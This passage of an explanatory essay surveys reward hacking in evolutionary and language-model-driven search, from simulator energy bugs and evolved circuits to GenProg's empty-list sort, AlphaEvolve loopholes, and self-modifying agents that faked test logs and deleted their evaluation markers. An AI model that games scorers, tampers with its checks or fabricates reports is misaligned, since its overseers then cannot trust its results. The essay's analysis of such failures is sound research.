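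These stories cannot show how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 surprising cases from 90 submissions. They do think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), collects 26 more cases from across machine learning. Both collections include only exploits that somebody noticed. To find them, Krcah had to watch his creatures move, and Ellefsen and colleagues had to look inside their networks. If the highest-scoring rock arrangement had been wrong but had looked like ordinary geology, the expert might have accepted it.

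## What happens when the simulator, hardware or test suite has a flaw?

Sims also evolved swimming creatures and scored them by speed. This score was reasonable, unlike the one that had rewarded his land creatures for falling, because a creature that moves quickly through real water is swimming well. But Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, which exploited a fault in the code that calculated their motion.

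In the cases below, candidates scored well because of an error in something the fitness function relied on, such as a simulator, a test suite or an electronic instrument. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction for machine learning in general, between systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment.

### Energy from simulation errors

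A physics simulator advances in short time steps. Sims first used Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant throughout each step. For a step of length h, a body part at position x with velocity v and acceleration a gets

new position = x + h · v

new velocity = v + h · a.

The resulting errors are small in slow motion but can build up when the motion is fast. Consider a weight bobbing on a frictionless spring. Its energy should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by

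1 + (hω)²,

where ω is 2π times the number of bobs per second. With 1,000 steps per second, a weight that bobs once a second gains about 4% more energy every second. If it bobs ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but they gained free energy from the same kind of error. Faster twitching gave them more of it, so selection could increase their speed a little at a time.

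The jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in which the collision code threw a creature into the air if the corners of two of its own parts touched in a certain way. Sims fixed both problems, and his published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* comes with outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

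An adjustable time step can create its own flaw. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that chose the time step by a rule of thumb. It treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and simulated them in longer steps to save computing time. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells up, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

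A cell falling at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre into the floor during a step of 0.001 seconds and 1 centimetre during a step of 0.01 seconds. If the force that pushes it back out acts like a spring, the energy released grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can release 100 times as much. A real springy floor would return no more energy than the cell had spent compressing it. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator set its time step. Under the original rule, the time step depended on the robot's body, so selection could act on the accuracy of the simulation as well as on the robot.

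### Values outside a simulator's range

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. An arriving plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately found controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

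Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some controllers created a braking force larger than the program could store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest returns it to 0. The simulator calculated zero stress from zero force and gave the controller a perfect score, although the real force would have been enormous. Even a random controller can brake much too hard, so the exploit did not need a long series of small improvements, which may be why the search found it so quickly. Feldt then proposed using evolutionary search to find bugs in software, and Lehman and colleagues note that later researchers regarded this as important early work in their field.

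William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The search calculated each arrangement's energy using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space.

A common formula for the energy of two atoms at distance r shows how a respectable model can fail in this way:

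E(r) = A · e^(−Br) − C/r⁶.

A, B and C are positive constants. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The two balance sensibly at the distances for which physicists use the formula. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion rises only to A while the attraction grows without limit, so the formula gives overlapping atoms an infinitely low energy. A physicist would never propose such an arrangement, but a search for low energy will move towards it if nothing keeps the atoms apart.

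When the physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. In the next run, the algorithm again found very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### The reality gap

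A candidate that does well in a simulator often does worse in the real world. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between a simulated system's behaviour and the real system's. A gap can exist without any bug, because every simulation leaves something out. Selection tends to widen the gap. If two gaits are equally fast on a real floor, the search will favour the one whose speed the simulator overestimates. The same can happen when the simulator is a neural network trained on recorded experience, as it did with controllers evolved in a learned model of the video game Doom.

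Simulators can also make a task harder than it really is. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, the search took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that a bug had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, the arm slowly moved its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target. The networks had adapted to the bug, and a real arm with a working motor would not need this movement.

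Designers can avoid errors in the simulated physics by testing every candidate on physical hardware, but a candidate can then depend on any physical property of the equipment and its surroundings.

### Thompson's tone-discriminating chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that evolved on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by rewriting its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally use a clock or external timing components for this, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task impossible. The chip's cells respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long.

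Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. To score it, a computer loaded the bits and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness was

F = (1/10) · |k₁ · S₁ − k₂ · S₁₀|,

where S₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1-kilohertz tone and S₁₀ is the sum for the 10-kilohertz tone. The score rises as the two average voltages move apart, regardless of which is higher.

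Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ to block an exploit. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, so with equal constants, a useless circuit that copied its input to its output scored above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Making the constants differ by less than 1% reduced these circuits' score to zero. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because he recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0, so the score gave no credit for small improvements.

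The best of the 50 random circuits in the first population produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds.

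Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 of the 100 mattered. A few of those had no path of connections to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers follow rules that let them treat each cell as either on or off, but the search had used the cells' continuous electrical behaviour. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit's timing depended on a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance.

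Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab and exploited peculiarities of one chip. Thompson's measurements show less sensitivity than this suggests. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range of the run, centred on about 31°C. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, it gave the wrong output for one of the tones a small fraction of the time. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the formerly best circuit scored about 7% lower. But another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

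### Is Thompson's circuit an exploit?

Whether the circuit counts as an exploit depends on the goal. Thompson wanted to find out what a search could do with all the physical behaviour of a chip, and the circuit did distinguish the tones, so by that standard it is an invention. Thompson also thought it used much less silicon than a human designer would need.

A manufacturer would want a design that works on every chip of the same model, in hot and cold rooms. Testing on one chip in one laboratory is not enough for that goal, because a high score there is weak evidence of how the circuit would perform elsewhere. Thompson recognised this and proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. The circuit is best described as an invention that does not transfer well, since it would count as an exploit only if the goal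 had been a design for general use.

Whitley and colleagues found a much larger loss when they evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third ran at a different frequency, about 30 kilohertz. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. Ordinary manufacturing differences therefore had a modest effect on the hand-designed circuit but were enough to stop the evolved one. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62°C, the evolved circuit's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero.

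This oscillator also had a fault on its own chip. The evaluator counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, which does not show whether the pulses are evenly spaced. The best circuit achieved the target count, but its output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. Later measurements differed from the target by as much as 100 hertz.

Software can also depend on the system that runs it. Babak Hodjat used evolutionary search to solve a standard problem in which a program has to forward the correct one of several input signals. The evolved solution had fewer rules than seemed possible, so the researchers suspected a bug in the scoring and tested every possible case, but the solution passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. Lehman and colleagues compare this to Thompson's circuit. The program might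 give wrong answers on an engine that evaluated the rules in another order.

Some researchers deliberately look for useful physical effects of this kind. *Evolution in Materio* describes an experiment, loosely based on Thompson's, that used liquid crystal to distinguish tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz. Some attempts succeeded, but the system was not very stable.

### An oscillator that became a radio

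Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. He used ten transistors connected by programmable switches. He left out the capacitors that conventional oscillators use for timing, because large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For signals above 60 hertz, the fitness was

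F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the signal's average strength, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The constant k sets the weight of the frequency term. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor rewards closeness to the target. A circuit below 60 hertz scored only for strength, because the 50-hertz hum of the British mains might otherwise have registered as an oscillation.

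Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. In other runs, some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. A signal did not have to match the target exactly; one that averaged 20 kilohertz, with readings between 18 and 22, would earn about 65% of the maximum score for frequency. These circuits used the circuit board's copper tracks as an aerial, connected through an open switch with a very high resistance. Bird and Layzell also report that many circuits that did not oscillate produced a higher output voltage when someone brought a hand close.

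The evolved radio is an exploit because Layzell wanted a circuit that would generate its own signal. He had blocked one outside source, the mains, but not radio waves. Bird and Layzell still value the result because the search produced a sensor that nobody had planned. They argue that this would be practically impossible in a simulation, where the programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the environment, such as radio waves, can affect the circuit.

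Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because its internal resistance gave current a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical oscillator by as much as 30%. Simulated versions of the oscillators did not oscillate, even with the expected stray capacitance included, so the reality gap also affects designs moved from hardware to simulation.

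### Bugs in games

Games are popular tests for search methods because they provide a score automatically. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. The search found two bugs. In one, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and collects the points for killing the enemy. The game does not deduct a life, so the player can repeat this until the time limit.

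Nobody seems to have known about the other bug. After a particular sequence of moves completes the first level, the game does not advance to the next. Instead, the platforms blink, and the player gains a huge number of points by moving around almost aimlessly. The score counter goes up only to 99,999, so it rolled over many times during a run. The record rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million, although the network had not become better at the game as people normally play it. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug.

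In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output passed through an exponential function, so it could choose squares very far away. An output of 5 gives a coordinate of about 148, and an output of 12 gives about 163,000. The search settled on opening with an extremely distant move, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square. A square board 100,000 positions wide has 10 billion positions, so these programs ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

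The score came from games against other programs, so their weakness was a flaw in the evaluator. A human playing on paper would have ignored the distant move and quickly made five in a row.

A flaw can also be in code that the designers did not write. In NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots, the designers expected players to build walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. The wiggle worked because of a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's commercial game engine, and the robots learned to go around the walls only after the designers blocked it.

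### Tests that broken programs pass

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* that GenProg uses two kinds of test. Some tests trigger the bug, so the original program fails them. Others check what the program already does correctly and should keep doing. A candidate that passes more tests has a higher fitness.

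MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. Holland's sorting test from the first section has the same weakness.

Software researchers call wrong repairs that pass every test *overfitting patches*. On QuixBugs, a benchmark of 40 small faulty programs, repair tools found 64 patches that passed all the tests, covering 15 of the programs. Further checks rejected 33 of these patches as overfitting. This count is better evidence of how often test suites miss wrong repairs than a collection of anecdotes, although the proportion depends on the tests and tools.

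In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, to stop programs that would otherwise run forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and these never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. The researchers had used processor time as a proxy for how long a program had been running. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped the sleeping programs too.

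A third GenProg experiment compared each program's output with the correct answers, which were in text files on the same computer. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the programs and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without them the test code gave it and the others perfect scores.

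Selection did not favour this candidate, because the deletion raised every other score as well. A single random change could cause this because candidates could modify the evaluator's files and the damage lasted after the test. The candidate had changed the evaluator itself, whereas the empty list only exploited a gap in the tests. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually solved the problem in all three GenProg cases, and the search then produced working repairs.

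In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat had already seen a program interfere with its own scoring. His program Eurisko made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, and it could write new rules. It varied its rules and favoured those with a high numerical worth, although it was not a genetic algorithm. A rule could earn worth by contributing to valuable discoveries. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. When he watched the rule run, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko recorded a promising conjecture.

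## How do searches driven by language models exploit their scorers?

GenProg found its exploits through random changes to code. The language models in 2025 and 2026 systems have learned from a great deal of existing software, and they usually receive a task description as well as the scores. Searches that use these models still find exploits, and how often they do depends heavily on what the evaluator checks.

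### An audit of 600 runs

The best measurements come from IBM. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-examined the logs of 600 runs. As in the group's earlier comparison of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, each system had 40 runs on each of five tasks. All the runs used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. For comparison, the researchers also had the model write 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

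One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, about five times the score from independent sampling. When the researchers reran the program, they found that its schedule contained only 3 of the 300 transactions, an omission the scorer had never checked for.

Once the researchers excluded such programs, the best score on the task was about 4,400, and AdaEvolve lost its large lead over the other two systems. Its score fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 times to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 times because all 40 of its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

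Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task had an exploit as their best program. But researchers often report the best result from many runs, and an exploit that scores five times higher than the rest will always be that result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of producing such an exploit, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit about 64% of the time.

Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score that exploit produced. Once an exploit scores highest, it appears in later prompts, and the language model keeps writing new versions of it.

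Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs on the other four tasks too.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (sending data between cloud servers) | a plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | a plan that understates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (serving requests to a language model) | a server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
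| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The false prices in Cloudcast were the hardest to detect. The simulator took the details of each network link from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so a plan could deliver all the data and still appear to cost a fraction of the true price. Rerunning the program reproduced the false price exactly. The researchers found the fault only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

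In the two mathematical tasks, the evaluators validate the output themselves. In the Heilbronn problem, for example, the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, and the evaluator rejects any arrangement with a point outside the permitted region. None of the 240 winning programs on these two tasks was an exploit. The language model and the search systems were the same for every task, so the evaluators probably account for most of the difference between tasks.

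Evolution's contribution also looks smaller in the audit. Researchers usually compare methods that have produced the same number of programs, but some programs take more tokens to produce than others. A token is a word or part of a word that the language model reads or writes. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

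When both methods used the same number of tokens and the exploits were removed, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairings of task and system, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. The other three pairings were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23 to 28%. These margins may understate the value of longer searches, since evolution's scores were still rising at the largest budget compared, while sampling's had almost levelled off. Evolution's advantage also varied by model, averaging 30% on the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but about 2% with gpt-5-mini.

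Equalising the tokens did not correct the false result in transaction scheduling, because the search had found the exploit early, using few tokens. AdaEvolve's ratio remained 5.06 until the researchers checked the programs.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem. Some of their verifiers were "leaky" because they tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at every multiple of 0.01. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at all 101 points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A finer grid would catch this function but not a similar one that oscillates faster. Other loopholes arose when an evaluation relied on a cheap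 language model that gave unreliable answers.

Mathematicians from outside Google also encountered reward hacking. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call reward hacking a frequent failure in these experiments but give no rate. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews and discussions with the participants.

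One participant said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a programmer can define a list-like object and choose what number it returns as its length. If an evaluator counts the spheres in an arrangement by taking the length of a list, an object with ten entries could return 1,000 and receive that score. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but the candidate can control the result because it supplies the object that the function measures.

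Another participant said that often, when a run seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so participants mostly judged progress from the score chart and pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced. Before each experiment, an automatic reviewer checked the set-up for known loopholes, but new ones still emerged during the runs.

Mathematicians sometimes had to accept a less exact score to give the search any guidance. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. As with the touching cylinders, a simple count gave too little guidance, so the participant asked about partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team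 suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. If the penalty were too small, the search could settle on nearly complete solutions, which would be useless.

Google DeepMind researchers ran into two kinds of evaluation problem when they used AlphaEvolve for safety research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, which takes far less computation than having a second language model review every request. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

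The gain on new data was smaller than the gain measured during the search. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and Kramár and colleagues think that a large early improvement came from selecting lucky runs. A candidate could benefit from this flaw in the evaluator without doing anything unusual. They reduced the problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

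The clearer exploit arose in a separate search for prompts to test the safeguards. Some candidates were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. The researchers changed the rule to count them as failures. They write that surprising failures like this were common and recommend starting with small runs and tracking measures the search does not optimise.

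### Caches, graphics chips and self-modifying agents

A search for ways to save computer memory produced an exploit by deleting a few characters. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores information about every token in a *key-value cache*, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' information to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. They scored each policy by how well the model still answered questions after discarding part of its cache.

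Each policy ranked the tokens and then kept the top k. One mutation removed the code that cut the list to k, so the policy kept every token. The model lost no information, so the policy received an artificially high score. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an instruction to discard 88% of the cache, a valid policy keeps about 490 tokens, but this one would have kept all 4,096.

The score measured the quality of the answers but not whether a policy saved memory. Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator check how many tokens each policy kept and treat the output as invalid if the policy exceeded the memory limit, however good the answers were. Their final policy scored 84.6 out of 100 on one test at 88% compression, compared with 69.2 for the best existing method of the same kind.

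Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a more public failure in February 2025. It announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. Outside programmers soon found that a kernel with a very large reported speed-up was slower than the standard code. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results, so they could be fast without computing the right answer.

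The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own software. The researchers noticed that some agents produced fake logs of tests they had not run. They then had the system work on this problem, using a score that relied on special markers in the agent's records to detect false logs. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. Like the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files, this agent disabled part of its own evaluation. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change to the agents.

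### When the judge is a language model

Some qualities are hard to measure with ordinary code, so designers use a second language model to judge the candidates. A candidate can then raise its score by misleading that model.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case from ACES, a system that generates varied programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution to target a given set of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. After the system verifies that the code works, a second model labels the skills the puzzle requires. A MAP-Elites archive has a cell for each combination of skills, and the label determines which cell the puzzle goes in. The goal is to fill as many cells as possible.

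In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The model writing the puzzles began to put comments at the top of its code listing the skills that each puzzle supposedly required, even when the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The labelling model repeated the comments' claims without analysing the code. Most of the archive filled up, so the system appeared to have produced many different difficult puzzles when it had mostly produced simple code with false labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

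The first model's behaviour has a simpler explanation than lying, which is what Dharna and colleagues call it. The prompt named the skills that the puzzle should require, and a language model can repeat them in a comment much more easily than it can write a puzzle that needs them all. The archive rewarded both equally. The flaw was in the feature that sorts candidates into cells. In a quality-diversity search, that feature is as much a part of the evaluator as the fitness function.

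Rainbow Teaming is a MAP-Elites search for prompts that reveal weaknesses in a language model's safety training. Many of the prompts fooled the scoring model instead, and the researchers replaced that model's scores with direct comparisons between responses.

Both teams noticed the problem by examining what was in the archive. The searches would have looked successful by the number of filled cells or the average score.

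### Ninety runs with no successful access to the evaluator

Some searches have produced good scores without any sign of an exploit. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent works on a program over a long conversation and can run its own experiments before submitting the program for scoring. The researchers compared this system with OpenEvolve and with a version that could not run experiments. They tested each system with three language models on two tasks, packing items into bins as they arrive and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Each system ran five times with each model on each task, for a total of 90 runs.

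The evaluator scored programs on hidden examples. But when a program failed, the system returned its error messages, which can reveal where the evaluator's files are. Peng and colleagues audited all 90 runs and found that no program had gained access to the evaluator or the hidden examples.

The results on new examples support the audit. The programs from AgenticEvolve were tested on a standard set of packing problems that the search had not used. On average, they used 2.9 to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the language model, compared with 5.8% more for the rule that the search started from. A program that only exploited the scorer would not be expected to do better than that rule on these problems.

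In an earlier run outside those 90, where the task was to discover equations from data, a candidate used a file path in an error message to locate the training data. Peng and colleagues then removed such details from the feedback and repeated the affected runs. Agents still tried to reach hidden data in the final runs, but the audit found no successful attempt. The operating system did not block these attempts, so the researchers relied on restrictions in their own software and on checking afterwards.

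Four of the 90 final programs adjusted their own settings for a fixed amount of time when they started, so their scores could change if the computer evaluating them was busy. When the researchers rescored them, only one score changed, by less than 0.001.

Ninety runs without a successful access are too few to show that it is very rare. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of success, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. That range includes the 2.5% that Oved and colleagues found in transaction scheduling, although the two studies looked for different kinds of exploit.

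### What do language models change?

Unlike random mutation, a language model can use a description of the goal in its prompt, and most of the changes it writes are plausible attempts to meet that goal. This may be why 117 of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended with a valid schedule, although the scorer would have given an invalid one a score five times as high. But selection still uses only the score, so a single exploit can take over a run even if the model rarely writes one.

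Language models can also find exploits that random mutation would almost never reach. For example, redefining the length of a list takes a few lines of code, and the score doesn't change until all of them are right. In classic genetic programming, the designer's building blocks might not allow it at all. A language model has seen many examples of such code and can write it in one step. Its knowledge of ordinary computer systems also lets it use information such as a file path in an error message.

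Other exploits need no such knowledge. The eviction policy that kept every token came from deleting a few characters, which a random mutation could also do. Schedules that leave out most of the work resemble the empty list that GenProg returned. Any search that could edit the code could probably have exploited these flaws.

Comments don't change how a program runs, and an ordinary evaluator ignores them, but they can affect a search that uses a language model. In ACES they changed the label, and in other systems a comment in a successful program can influence the model that writes the next version. Late in their search for probes, Kramár and colleagues saw comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". They attribute these comments to a prompt that had asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

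Dharna and colleagues argue that language models "supercharge" the older failures. In one of their examples, from reinforcement learning, researchers used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to reward an agent playing the video game NetHack. The agent then had to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. It was credited with success 40% of the time, far more often than expected, because it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. These make other monsters appear to change shape at random, and when one looked like the Oracle, the game counted the task as complete. Earlier methods had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore the game more deeply.

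This supports the view that better searches find more loopholes, but it is a single case, and the explanation is the researchers' guess. The IBM audit allows only a weak comparison between language models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs the researchers checked scheduled every transaction, while gpt-5-mini produced three exploits in 120 runs. If the two models were equally likely to produce exploits, all three would come from gpt-5-mini by chance about one time in eight. A better test would run random mutation and several language models against the same flawed evaluators, with the same budget, and count the exploits each one finds.

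## When does more search make a flawed objective worse?

A score can be accurate for most candidates and still fail to identify the best ones. How much harm this does depends on how extensively the algorithm searches, as a single fault in the knapsack problem shows. The knapsack can hold a weight of up to 10, and the most valuable set that fits is A, E and F, worth 22. Suppose the program stores the total weight in four bits, which can hold only 0 to 15, so a weight of 16 rolls over to 0, much as the braking force did in Feldt's aircraft simulator. The six items together weigh 21, but the program records this as 5, so it accepts the set and gives it a score of 43.

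The fault affects only the ten of the 64 sets that weigh 16 or more, but these score between 33 and 43, higher than any correctly scored set. If a search draws n sets at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps one of these exploits is 1 − (54/64)^n. In the table, a set that does not fit has a true value of 0.

| Sets drawn | Chance of keeping an exploit | Average score of the set kept | Average true value |
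|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 40% | 23.7 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 82% | 34.7 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 97% | 38.8 | 0.7 |

A little search helps because it usually picks the best of several sets whose scores reflect their true value. The true value peaks at three draws, and from six draws onwards the search does worse than picking one set at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

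Most exploits are much rarer than ten in 64. If one candidate in a million is an exploit, random search needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of finding one, and a run of 50,000 would find one only 5% of the time. A small trial run can therefore find no exploits even though a longer run with the same evaluator would.

### How fast an exploit spreads

A genetic algorithm has to find an exploit only once, because selection then copies it. Suppose the exploit has the highest score in a population of N. By the rule given earlier for tournaments of s candidates, each generation raises the other candidates' expected share to the power s. That share starts at 1 − 1/N, and after t generations it is about

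(1 − 1/N)^(s^t) ≈ e^(−s^t/N).

The takeover is nearly complete when this share falls to 1/N, or one candidate. Solving for t gives

t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s.

For tournaments of two and a population of 100, this gives the nine generations mentioned earlier. An exploit takes about 17 generations to spread through a population of 10,000, which is less than twice as long, and the larger population is also more likely to contain an exploit in the first place.

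The formula ignores crossover, mutation and luck. In a population of 100 with tournaments of two, there is a 13% chance that no tournament includes the single exploit, which then disappears unless elitism preserves it. Mutation can also break an exploit, but this one is fairly robust because removing any single item except E from the full knapsack leaves a weight of at least 16. At a mutation rate of 1/6, a mutated copy of the full set is still an exploit 72% of the time. In the audit by Oved and colleagues, the 69 programs that shared one exploit were also distinct variants.

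### The optimiser's curse

More search also inflates scores when the evaluator has no bug but is imprecise. Suppose each candidate's score F is its true value G plus an independent error X, where G and X are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across all candidates, but they are positive on average among the winners because a positive error helps a candidate win.

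G and X have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score, G + X. The score has a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 candidates averages √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. About 2.29 of that is true value and the rest is error. The winning score therefore overstates the candidate's true value by about 2.29 on average, an effect called the *optimiser's curse*.

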